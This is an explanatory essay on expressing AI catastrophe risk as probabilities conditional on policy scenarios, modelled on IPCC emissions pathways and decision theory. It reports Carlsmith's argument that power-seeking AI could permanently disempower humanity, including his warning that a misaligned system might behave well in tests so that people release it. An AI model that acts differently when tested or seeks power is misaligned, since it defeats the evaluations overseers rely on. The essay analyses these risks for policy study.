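# Stating the likelihood of AI catastrophe conditional on human choices

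## What a likelihood conditional on a scenario says

A conditional likelihood is the probability of an outcome given that a described scenario occurs. Climate assessments rely on such likelihoods. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, gives a range of warming for each of several emissions pathways and mostly declines to forecast which pathway people will choose. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe usually give a single unconditional number, which has to include a guess about what governments and companies will do. Whether they should give conditional likelihoods instead depends partly on what each kind of number means and how probability theory relates the two.

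### Probability as degree of belief

Most people who state a probability of AI catastrophe mean a degree of belief, which is how confident they are, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the catastrophe will happen. It is not a frequency, like the failure rate of a light bulb, because nobody can run the next fifty years many times and count the catastrophes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces the idea to Augustus De Morgan in 1847, and then to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who tied it to betting in the twentieth century. On de Finetti's analysis, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks 11 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar has a degree of belief of 11%.

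Actual bets can't measure how strongly a person believes the world will end, because anyone who won by betting on it could not spend the money. The usual solution is to define the degree of belief as the price the person regards as fair for such a bet, whether or not she ever makes one.

A conditional probability is a degree of belief under a supposition. The standard definition is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0.

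The left side means "the probability of A given B". For a fair die, the probability of a 1 given an odd number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The probability of A given B is also the fair price for a bet on A that is cancelled, with the stake returned, if B does not happen.

People often judge P(A | B) directly, without knowing P(B), even though P(B) appears in the ratio. An engineer can say how likely a dam is to fail in a flood of a given height without any view on how likely the flood is. Some theorists, including Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, took conditional probability as the basic notion instead of defining it by the ratio. In an assessment, an author who refuses to say how likely a scenario is can therefore still coherently say how likely an outcome would be if the scenario held.

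*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines the IPCC's likelihood terms as probability ranges: "very likely" means 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "unlikely" 0–33% and "very unlikely" 0–10%. The IPCC kept the same percentages in its 2021 assessment. The ranges deliberately overlap, so anything very unlikely is also unlikely. Authors may base a likelihood on statistics, model runs or elicited expert views, so the scale can express degrees of belief.

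Under the same guidance, authors whose findings depend on other findings should judge their certainty about the cause and the effect separately, and accept that certainty about the cause may be low. Mastrandrea and colleagues thought this approach especially suitable where the conditional outcome is both well established and of high consequence. AI catastrophe would clearly be of high consequence, but it is much less clear that anyone's conditional estimates of it are well established.

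### Scenario, projection and forecast

The IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary to its latest full review of the physical science, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. It describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". "Pathway" means nearly the same thing but emphasizes the route over time as well as the end point. A baseline is the scenario against which an author compares the others, and "business as usual" is a common name for a baseline that assumes no new policies and a continuation of recent trends.

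A projection states what follows if a scenario holds, while a forecast states what will happen. The same model run can be presented as either, depending on whether the author claims that the scenario will hold. "If no state limits AI development, the risk is 20%" is a projection, and someone who expects every state to impose limits next year can sincerely assert it. "No state will limit AI development, and the risk is 20%" is a forecast, which that person would have to reject because they expect limits.

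Not all researchers follow these definitions. The IPCC's *The definition and purpose of scenarios* (2007) notes that some use "scenario" to mean their best guess at the most likely outcome, which is a forecast. Others assign explicit probabilities to inputs such as population growth and derive a distribution of outcomes, and the IPCC notes that these likelihoods have a large subjective component. For its own purposes, the IPCC cites a 1994 list of uses for emissions scenarios: to work out the climate consequences if nobody acts to cut emissions, to do the same for particular policies, to explore the options for mitigation and adaptation and their costs, and to inform negotiations. None of these uses requires knowing which scenario will come true. A negotiator, for example, wants to know what each possible agreement would lead to so that she can help decide which one to adopt.

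At least one large study of AI risk already uses the scenario form. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no further safeguards specific to AI. In the other, they make what MIT Sloan describes as cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers say their percentages summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, so they are degrees of belief in the sense above.

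### What counts as a catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democratic norms. They concede that these markers may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths than to one million.

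Much of the public discussion is about a worse outcome. People usually discuss it in terms of "p(doom)", informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use the term to mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

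A million deaths is roughly one eight-thousandth of humanity, so a threshold of a million deaths is far below extinction. The experts in the 2026 study give most of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, while forecasters in an earlier tournament, whom the same study cites, put human extinction from AI at about 3% this century. These estimates don't contradict each other, because they are for different events over different periods. Two probabilities of catastrophe are comparable only if they use the same threshold, period and scenario.

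### The rule that links the two kinds of statement

Suppose that an author has settled on a threshold and a period, and has divided the future into scenarios so that exactly one of them will come about. An overall estimate, meaning the probability of catastrophe with no scenario assumed, then relates to the conditional likelihoods by a simple rule:

P(catastrophe) = sum over scenarios s of P(s) × P(catastrophe | s)

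Here P(s), the scenario weight, is the probability of scenario s. A catastrophe would occur in exactly one of the scenarios, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up, so P(catastrophe) is the sum of P(catastrophe and s) over all the scenarios. By the ratio definition, each term in that sum equals P(s) × P(catastrophe | s), which gives the rule.

To illustrate the rule, suppose AI could follow one of three pathways: an unrestrained race between developers, voluntary safeguards, or enforced international limits. An assessor judges the risk of catastrophe to be 20% in a race, 8% under voluntary safeguards and 2% under enforced limits. She gives the pathways weights of 30%, 60% and 10%. Then several governments announce that they will negotiate a treaty, and she changes the weights to 10%, 50% and 40%.

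| Pathway (all figures invented) | Risk if the pathway holds | Weight before | Adds to overall | Weight after | Adds to overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | 20% | 30% | 6.0 points | 10% | 2.0 points |
| Voluntary safeguards | 8% | 60% | 4.8 points | 50% | 4.0 points |
| Enforced international limits | 2% | 10% | 0.2 points | 40% | 0.8 points |
| Overall estimate | | | 11% | | 6.8% |

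Her overall estimate has fallen by more than a third, from 11% to 6.8%, entirely because her opinion about governments changed. She has learned nothing new about AI, and her view of how dangerous it is on each pathway has not changed. On the IPCC's scale, her estimate has still moved from "unlikely" to "very unlikely".

If two people each used one of these sets of weights, one would give an overall estimate of 11% and the other 6.8%. They would agree on every conditional figure and differ only about politics, but a listener would naturally think they disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The gap could be wider, because an overall estimate is a weighted average of the conditional ones. People who accept the figures of 20%, 8% and 2% could give any overall estimate from 2% to 20%, depending on which pathway they expect.

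Agreement on the overall figure can mislead just as badly, because it can hide disagreement about the conditional risks. Suppose a third person keeps the original weights but puts those risks at 15%, 10% and 5%. Her total is 4.5 + 6 + 0.5, which is again 11%, but she disagrees with the first assessor about the risk on every pathway. The difference matters for policy, since she thinks a race is three times as dangerous as enforced limits, while the first assessor thinks it is ten times as dangerous.

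Published values of p(doom) are hard to interpret without scenarios. The figures that Axios collects run from about 10% to 99.99%, but they don't come with scenarios, so readers can't tell how much of the spread reflects views about the technology and how much reflects views about what people will do. Some of the spread must also come from different meanings of "doom". Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher whose own figure is 10–20%, calls such numbers gut feeling. He may well be right, but it is still useful to separate gut feelings about the technology from those about human choices, such as whether countries will agree to treaties.

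The rule constrains how a person's probabilities relate to one another, but following it doesn't make any of them correct. The reason to obey it is the one Ramsey gave for obeying the laws of probability in general, which is that a person who breaks them can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives 6% to a catastrophe in a race and 5% to a catastrophe on any other pathway, but only 8% to a catastrophe overall. A bettor could sell her bets on the first two for a total of 11 cents, each paying a dollar if that catastrophe happens, and buy the same kind of bet on the third from her for 8 cents. The bettor would keep 3 cents whatever happened, because the payouts cancel. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person can avoid one and still hold beliefs that have no basis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the rules of probability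 alone would permit a person to be certain that a sentence rules the universe.

The rule also requires scenarios that do not overlap and that together cover every possible future. If the assessor in the example had put only 50% on voluntary safeguards and held back 10% for futures that nobody had described, her three pathways would contribute 10.2 points, and the undescribed futures could add between 0 and 10 more. Climate pathways leave out many futures. The IPCC says that each of its "representative" concentration pathways is only one of many possible scenarios that would lead to the same strength of warming influence. Each pathway would have to stand for a broad family of futures, as each of the three AI pathways does, before anyone could weight and add them.

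A likelihood conditional on a broad family of scenarios is itself an average. "Voluntary safeguards" might mean promises that companies keep, with a risk of 4%, or promises that they abandon under pressure, with a risk of 12%. An assessor who thinks the two equally likely will report 8% for the pathway, and that figure depends partly on a forecast of how companies will behave. Two people who both report 8% may have quite different safeguards in mind. Describing the pathway more exactly moves some of the guesswork about human conduct out of the conditional figure and into the weights, but no description of usable length will move all of it. Authors can therefore separate their assumptions about people from their forecasts only to a degree, and they decide how far to take the separation.

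The assessor in the example must decide which of seven numbers to publish: three conditional likelihoods, three weights, and an overall estimate calculated from the other six. She could publish only the conditional likelihoods, as the IPCC does, and leave readers to judge for themselves what people will do. She could publish only the 11%, as people do when they state a p(doom), but most readers couldn't then work out any of the numbers behind it. Or she could publish all seven, including the weights, which amount to a forecast of what the governments and companies she is trying to advise will do.

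## How climate assessments attach likelihoods to emissions pathways

According to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), part of its Sixth Assessment Report, the world would very likely be 3.3–5.7°C warmer in 2081–2100 than in 1850–1900 under SSP5-8.5, a pathway with very high emissions. The best estimate is 4.4°C. Under SSP1-1.9, the pathway with the lowest emissions, the best estimate is 1.4°C and the very likely range is 1.0–1.8°C. Each of these figures comes from a chain of steps that starts with a story about society and ends with a term from the IPCC's likelihood scale. The published range covers the uncertainty in some steps, but in others researchers fix a value.

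### From a storyline to a likelihood

The "SSP5" in SSP5-8.5 is one of five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which are storylines about population, economic growth, technology and politics. In SSP5, economies grow and technology advances rapidly, and people use a lot of energy, mostly from fossil fuels. The IPCC's physical science working group does not assess the SSPs and says it is neutral about their assumptions. The range of 3.3–5.7°C therefore excludes the large uncertainty about how society will develop.

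Researchers then turn the storyline into emissions using integrated assessment models, which are computer models of the economy, energy and land use. They have to make assumptions about things the storyline leaves open, such as the cost of solar power and the strength of climate policy. In SSP5-8.5, CO2 emissions roughly double by 2050, but another team could start from the same storyline and arrive at different emissions. To deal with this, the designers of the newest pathways asked modelling teams for alternative versions of each one and selected a single "marker" version to pass on to climate modellers (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*). From then on, everyone treats the emissions as given, so the range for SSP5-8.5 doesn't include uncertainty about them.

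Land and ocean have taken up about 56% of human CO2 emissions per year over the past six decades, according to the IPCC summary drafted by Allan, Arias and colleagues. That share could change as plants, soils and oceans respond to warming, so the CO2 concentration that a given emissions pathway would produce is uncertain. The climate model runs for the Sixth Assessment left this uncertainty out, because the modellers supplied predetermined CO2 concentrations instead of emissions. For the new pathways, Van Vuuren and colleagues want most runs to start from emissions, so that each model calculates its own concentrations. They expect the results to spread more widely. If the next assessment gives wider ranges of warming for similar pathways, part of the reason may be that the runs now include this uncertainty, and the change would not be a sign that the physics has become less certain.

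Higher concentrations of greenhouse gases change the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it. This change is called radiative forcing and is measured in watts per square metre. The "8.5" in SSP5-8.5 is the approximate forcing in 2100. Forcing is uncertain even for the recent past, partly because aerosols (fine particles in the air) offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases. The IPCC estimates that human activity had added 2.72 watts per square metre by 2019, with a range from 1.96 to 3.48. Climate models calculate somewhat different forcings from the same concentrations, so the spread of their results includes some of this uncertainty.

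How much the planet warms for a given forcing depends on climate sensitivity, usually expressed as the long-run warming from a doubling of CO2. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a very likely range of 2–5°C. The models used for the Sixth Assessment had a wider range of sensitivities than this and a higher average, so the IPCC for the first time combined their projections with observations of past warming and its own separate assessment of sensitivity. The warming figures therefore depend partly on expert judgment about how far to trust the models.

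They are also averages over 20 years. Natural fluctuations can move a single year's temperature by about 0.25°C in either direction, and averaging removes most of that effect. A single year above 1.5°C does not mean global warming has reached 1.5°C in the IPCC's sense.

Finally, the authors attach a likelihood term, here "very likely", which allows up to a 10% chance that warming would fall outside 3.3–5.7°C even if emissions followed SSP5-8.5 exactly. They can also state their confidence, a separate judgment about how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. For climate sensitivity, for example, they have high confidence in the lower end of the very likely range but only medium confidence in the upper end. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), written for an IPCC workshop, still cites the 2010 guidance when it explains confidence statements. This suggests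 that the Seventh Assessment, now in preparation, will use much the same language, although the IPCC has not reviewed or endorsed the paper.

The IPCC's main results for the five pathways are as follows. The temperatures are best estimates of warming since 1850–1900, with very likely ranges in brackets.

| Pathway | CO2 emissions | 2021–2040 (°C) | 2041–2060 (°C) | 2081–2100 (°C) | Passing 2°C this century |
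|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | Net zero around 2050 | 1.5 (1.2–1.7) | 1.6 (1.2–2.0) | 1.4 (1.0–1.8) | Extremely unlikely |
| SSP1-2.6 | Net zero after 2050 | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) | Unlikely |
| SSP2-4.5 | Near current levels until mid-century | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) | 2.0 (1.6–2.5) | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) | Extremely likely |
| SSP3-7.0 | Roughly double by 2100 | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) | 2.1 (1.7–2.6) | 3.6 (2.8–4.6) | Would happen |
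| SSP5-8.5 | Roughly double by 2050 | 1.6 (1.3–1.9) | 2.4 (1.9–3.0) | 4.4 (3.3–5.7) | Would happen |

"Extremely likely" means at least 95% and "extremely unlikely" means at most 5%. For the two highest pathways, the IPCC states that warming would pass 2°C, without attaching a likelihood term. The last column is the closest analogue in climate science to a conditional statement about AI catastrophe, since it gives the likelihood of one event in one period under each pathway.

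### Society, forcing and policy as separate components

A name such as SSP5-8.5 combines a storyline about society with a forcing level, and researchers can vary the two separately. A rich, fast-growing society could end the century with high forcing if its governments ignored climate change, or with much lower forcing if they taxed carbon heavily. Researchers can therefore draw a grid with storylines along one side and forcing levels along the other, and ask what climate policies would bring each society to each level. Some combinations may be implausible. For example, a world of hostile blocs could struggle to cut emissions to zero together. The five pathways in the Sixth Assessment are cells in this grid.

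The separation works because the climate responds to emissions, whatever led people to produce them. CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Brazil warms the planet as much as a tonne from Belgium. The location of other pollutants and of land clearing does matter locally, but Van Vuuren and colleagues report that climate models do not agree on the regional effects. Once a study has fixed the emissions, the storyline behind them adds very little information about warming:

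P(warming | emissions and storyline) ≈ P(warming | emissions)

A researcher can therefore take the warming from a model run based on one storyline and study its effects on the society described in another. This is useful because the harm from a heatwave depends on how wealthy and well organised people are, as well as on the temperature.

The newest set has seven pathways, which the designers named for their emissions alone: High, High-to-Low, Medium, Medium-to-Low, Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative. Modelling teams working on High found that SSP3, a storyline of nationalism and regional conflict, could produce emissions similar to those of SSP5. They preferred SSP3 partly because its societies would find it harder to adapt, which makes the pathway more interesting for studies of climate damage. They chose SSP5 for High-to-Low because a rich and technologically advanced world could more plausibly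 cut its emissions fast after 2050. The Medium pathway assumes that climate policy stays as it was in 2025, counting only measures that governments are implementing and excluding pledges with no policy behind them.

AI has no obvious counterpart to emissions, a single measurable quantity through which almost every human choice affects the climate. The computing power that companies use to train AI systems is measurable, but two companies with the same computing power could take very different precautions. An estimate of risk conditional on computing power alone would therefore depend on a forecast of how companies behave, just as an estimate conditional on "voluntary safeguards" does.

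In a February letter to governments, the IPCC (2026) said that its Seventh Assessment will draw on the wider literature and on several scenario databases maintained by research communities, rather than on a single database. This is meant to let its authors assess a more diverse set of models and futures. One of these databases is the Scenario Compass Initiative. In its *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*, the IAMC, a consortium of integrated assessment modellers, asked for entries by 29 September 2026 for use in the first full draft. It particularly encouraged scenarios that explore equity or have unusual socioeconomic trajectories. The IPCC's letter contains no plan to say how likely any scenario is. Van Vuuren and colleagues also decline to give probabilities, though they require every pathway to be plausible, meaning that its chance of occurring is not negligible.

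### How much of the spread comes from human choices

In 2009 Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton introduced a way to measure how much each source contributes to the uncertainty in a climate projection. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026) credits them with dividing it into internal variability, model uncertainty and scenario uncertainty. Internal variability is the climate's own fluctuation, which would occur even if emissions stayed the same. Model uncertainty is the difference between models that receive the same emissions or concentrations, and scenario uncertainty is the difference between pathways. The method expresses each as a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, and adds them up:

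Total = internal variability + model uncertainty + scenario uncertainty

To separate internal variability from the rest, Hawkins and Sutton fitted a smooth curve to each model run. *Machine learning for weather and climate are worlds apart* (2020) uses this approach for global temperature, with 20 models and six scenarios. Its author counts the scatter around each curve as internal variability and assumes that it stays constant over time. Flavio Lehner and colleagues later replaced the fitted curves with large ensembles, in which scientists run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The runs in an ensemble share the same physics and the same pathway, so any differences between them must be internal variability. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) follows Lehner's method and sets out the three calculations:

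- Internal variability is the variance between runs of one model, averaged over the models.
- Model uncertainty is the variance between the models' average results.
- Scenario uncertainty is the variance between the pathways, after averaging all the models within each one.

The IPCC's table allows a rough version of this calculation. If each very likely range is the middle 90% of a bell curve, each pathway has a variance that combines model uncertainty with the internal variability left after 20 years of averaging. For 2081–2100, the average of these five variances is about 0.24 and the variance of the five best estimates is about 1.23, so differences between pathways account for about 84% of the total variance. The same calculation gives about 51% for 2041–2060 and about 5% for 2021–2040.

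Scenario uncertainty becomes the largest source of uncertainty in projections of global temperature around the middle of the century and dominates by the end. Until then the choice of pathway makes little difference to temperature, because the CO2 already in the air and the slow turnover of power stations and vehicles leave little room for the pathways to diverge. The IPCC expects the difference in temperature trends between its low and high pathways to start to emerge from natural variability within around 20 years. It isn't clear that AI risk has a similar delay, because a company's decision to release or withhold a dangerous system could change the risk within weeks.

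The shares also depend on which pathways researchers include. Removing the highest and lowest pathways lowers the scenario share for 2081–2100 from 84% to about 73%. The formula gives every included pathway equal weight and every other future no weight. Hawkins and Sutton's "scenario uncertainty" therefore measures how widely the chosen pathways differ, not how likely anyone thinks each one is. Someone certain that emissions would follow SSP2-4.5 would have no uncertainty about the pathway, however many pathways the IPCC published.

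### Starting from a temperature limit

Governments often start with a temperature limit and ask how much more they can emit. The IPCC answers with carbon budgets, the total amounts of CO2 that people could still emit while keeping a stated chance of meeting the limit. The budgets below are in billions of tonnes, counted from the start of 2020.

| Temperature limit | 17% chance | 33% chance | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
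|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 900 | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1.7°C | 1,450 | 1,050 | 850 | 700 | 550 |
| 2.0°C | 2,300 | 1,700 | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

The budgets can be calculated because warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 that people have ever emitted. Every 1,000 billion tonnes likely adds 0.27–0.63°C, with a best estimate of 0.45°C. A larger budget keeps warming below the limit only if the true figure is lower, so it has a smaller chance of success. In the table, a further 900 billion tonnes would leave a 17% chance of staying below 1.5°C and an 83% chance of staying below 2°C.

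The calculation starts from the temperature, but the probability is conditional on emissions. "500 billion tonnes, 50%" means a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C if people emit that amount, not a 50% chance overall that they will meet the limit.

The percentages attached to carbon budgets include uncertainty about how much each tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet and about feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. They only partly include uncertainty about past warming, which alone could shift the budgets by 550 billion tonnes in either direction. They leave out uncertainty about how temperature will respond after emissions reach net zero. The IPCC estimates that this uncertainty amounts to 420 billion tonnes in either direction, almost as much as the whole budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

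The budgets are for CO2, but they also depend on how far people choose to cut methane and other gases that warm the planet. The IPCC had to assume the size of those cuts, and larger or smaller ones could change a budget by 220 billion tonnes or more. The 50% is therefore conditional on both a total for CO2 and an assumption about other gases, but the table's heading includes only the CO2 total.

Researchers also design pathways to meet a chosen likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues specify that the Low pathway should have a greater than 66% chance of keeping warming below 2°C at all times. They estimated its warming with a simple climate model, and runs of the full models will show whether it meets the target. Until those runs are complete, the statement that the Low pathway is "likely" to stay below 2°C mainly describes how the designers chose it.

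### What a reader cannot infer from the figures

The IPCC does not assess how likely each pathway is, so readers can't infer that SSP2-4.5 is the most likely from its position in the middle. Van Vuuren and colleagues give the same warning about the new Medium pathway. Readers also can't treat 2.8°C, the average of the five best estimates of warming for 2081–2100, as a forecast, because the average gives each pathway a weight of 20%, which nobody has defended.

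The five pathways do not cover every possible future, and the table gives no probability for warming in the futures it leaves out. The ranges therefore cannot be merged into a claim that warming will very likely be between 1.0°C and 5.7°C. That claim would be correct if the pathways did cover every future. Each pathway would have at least a 90% chance of ending inside the merged range, so the overall chance would be at least 90% whatever weights a reader gave the pathways.

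The upper end of a range isn't a worst case either. The IPCC says that warming well above the very likely range cannot be ruled out, and that a low-probability event such as the collapse of an ice sheet could happen even if warming stayed within that range. Its pathways also leave out rare natural events, such as several large volcanic eruptions within a few decades. Best estimates can be especially misleading here. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect the new set of pathways to produce warming of between about 1.5°C and almost 3.5°C in 2100, but according to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*, warming could exceed 4°C because the climate's response is uncertain.

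The gap in warming between two pathways measures the effect of a policy only if everything else is the same. SSP1-1.9 and SSP5-8.5 differ by 3.0°C at the end of the century, but they describe societies with different economies and technologies, and no single law or treaty would turn one into the other.

The figures also can't show whether a society could survive the warming its emissions cause. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modellers to leave climate damage out of the new pathways, because other researchers will use the results to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. In the High pathway, farms and factories therefore carry on as if the climate had not changed. Van Vuuren and colleagues consider the pathway plausible only on that assumption, which matters most where warming is greatest. Researchers can use the pathway to project how hot the world would become, but a world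 that hot might be too badly damaged to keep emitting so much.

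## Telling human choices apart from facts no one chooses

AI has no counterpart to emissions, so an assessor who wants to separate human choices from facts has to ask whether anyone could decide each input to an estimate. Decision theorists have developed several ways of doing this.

### Acts, states and outcomes

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described decisions in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the decision maker can do. A state, or state of nature, is a way the world might be that affects the result but that she can't choose. An outcome is what follows from an act in a given state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away, but he can't choose whether it is rotten.

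The same kind of table can describe a laboratory's decision about whether to release a new AI system. Here the state is how hard it is to achieve alignment, meaning to build a system whose goals don't conflict with what people want.

| Act (all figures are invented risks of catastrophe) | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Risk if both states are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2% | 30% | 16% |
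| Spend a year on safety first | 1% | 15% | 8% |

Savage's own states are so detailed that each act has exactly one outcome in each of them. "Alignment is hard" is much coarser, so the cells contain probabilities. The last column comes from this rule:

P(catastrophe | act) = sum over states n of P(n) × P(catastrophe | act, n)

The rule requires a probability for each state but not for the acts. An outsider who thinks the laboratory is 75% likely to release now would put the overall risk at 14%. That figure might be useful to an insurer but not to the laboratory, which needs to compare the 16% risk if it releases now with the 8% risk if it does not.

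The rule works only if the act doesn't affect which state holds. Suppose the laboratory used "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as its two states. Safety spending would then look pointless, because the money would be wasted if a catastrophe came and unnecessary if it didn't. The mistake is to treat catastrophe as a state when the spending changes its probability. (An act can also be evidence about a state without affecting it, as when only worried governments adopt strict rules.)

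Tables become unwieldy when one decision follows another. In the 1970s Ronald Howard, James Matheson and colleagues developed influence diagrams, which show a decision problem as a network. A rectangle, or decision node, represents something the decision maker chooses, and an oval, or chance node, represents something she doesn't. An arrow into an oval means its probabilities depend on the node the arrow comes from. An arrow into a rectangle means she will know the value of the node it comes from when she decides.

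Developers can't directly observe whether an AI system is aligned, so a diagram of the release decision has no arrow from alignment to release. They see test results, and Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warns that a misaligned system might have an incentive to behave well in tests so that people release it. Developers can therefore adopt a rule such as "release only systems that pass these tests", but they can't decide to release only safe systems. A scenario in which they release only safe systems assumes both that they chose a good rule and that the systems they released turned out to be safe.

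Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed a checklist called XLRM in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). X stands for external uncertainties outside the decision maker's control, L for the levers she controls, R for the relationships through which both produce results, and M for the measures she uses to judge those results. In climate policy, climate sensitivity is an X, a carbon tax is an L, a climate model supplies the R, and warming in 2100 is an M. RAND uses the scheme in robust decision methods, which look for policies that do tolerably well across many futures, but an assessor can use the list without them. The list is helpful because two people can agree about the facts and the available policies and still disagree about how they interact, or about what counts as a bad result.

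### Sorting the inputs to AI estimates

The difficulty of alignment counts as a state of nature, since no one can simply decide to make alignment easy. But people do choose how much to spend on it and what kind of system to build. Carlsmith points out that whether a system behaves safely in practice depends on its capabilities and circumstances as well as its objectives, so methods that work on a narrow, closely watched system may fail on an autonomous one. Strictly speaking, then, the state of nature is the relationship between what developers do and how safe the result is. "Alignment is hard" is shorthand for the possibility that even a lot of work would improve safety only a little.

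Developers choose the pace of scaling (how fast they increase the computing power used to train systems), how they release and secure those systems, and how much they spend on safety. Facts no one chooses limit all four choices. For example, no one can train a system on chips that don't exist. A company chooses how well to guard a system against theft, but whether that prevents theft depends partly on how skilled the thieves are.

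Timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, mix facts with choices. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, collect expected dates from 2027 to 2047 for transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Its arrival date depends on how much computing power and research it requires, which is a fact, and on how fast people supply them, which is a choice.

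An assessor can split a timeline by first estimating what the system requires and then working out when it would arrive at each pace of investment. Suppose the system needs either a thousand or a million times the computing power of today's largest training run, with equal probability. (These figures are invented, and the example ignores improvements in algorithms.) If developers multiply their computing power by ten every year, the system arrives in three years or in six. If an agreement slows them to a factor of ten every two years, it arrives in six years or in twelve. Its chance of arriving within five years is 50% at the fast pace and zero at the slow one. Someone who thought the two paces equally likely would say 25%, which readers could easily mistake for a statement about technology alone.

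Warning incidents, meaning accidents that alarm people without destroying them, also involve both facts and choices. Whether weak systems misbehave in ways that foreshadow the behaviour of stronger ones is a fact. Companies choose how widely to release the weak systems and how closely to monitor them, and governments choose how to respond to an accident. An assessor who gives a 20% chance of an accident that leads to a ban might mean a 50% chance of an accident and a 40% chance that governments respond to it with a ban (invented figures). Governments need to see the two probabilities separately, because they can decide on their response in advance.

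Earlier choices can affect that response too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, imagine that safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restrains the developers, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. In an influence diagram, safety spending would lower the risk by making each system less dangerous, but raise it by preventing accidents that might lead to a ban.

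Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. The size of the second effect is also very uncertain. The *Hindenburg* fire ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if a small technical fix could not easily have prevented it. These details can help an assessor estimate how governments would respond.

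### Carlsmith's six premises

In a report he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, Joseph Carlsmith asks how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what gaining power would let them do. Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The last column of the table sorts the premises into facts and choices.

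| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | Both: what the technology requires and how much people invest |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Mostly fact: whether planning and strategic awareness make AI more useful |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to release | 40% | Mostly fact, though regulation and liability affect which systems look attractive |
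| 4. Some released systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Largely choice: who releases what, and how people respond to earlier incidents |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Both: how fast capabilities grow and whether people contain the systems |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Partly a value judgment |

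The product of the six figures is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note about the change gives only the new total, so readers can't tell whether he changed his mind about the technology or about people.

Each figure after the first is conditional on earlier steps towards disaster, not on policies. The figures also contain a good deal of political forecasting. He gives a 35% chance that premise 4 is false, partly because he expects smaller incidents to come first, which people might respond to well, and because companies and governments would have strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as a reason.

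To take these forecasts out, an assessor can replace the figures for premises 4 and 5 with separate ones for each scenario. Suppose that after the first serious incidents the major governments either impose joint, binding limits or don't. Without limits, let premise 4 have a probability of 80% and premise 5 a probability of 60%. With limits, let them be 50% and 8%. If Carlsmith's other four figures stay as they are, the results are:

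- Without limits, the risk is 9.5%.
- With limits, it is 0.8%.

The scenario figures are invented, but they are consistent with his estimates. Someone who thought the two responses equally likely, given premises 1 to 3, would get his 65% for premise 4, 40% for premise 5 and 5% overall. But the risk is not 5% in either scenario, and a reader who saw only that number would not learn that the governments' response changes the risk by a factor of twelve.

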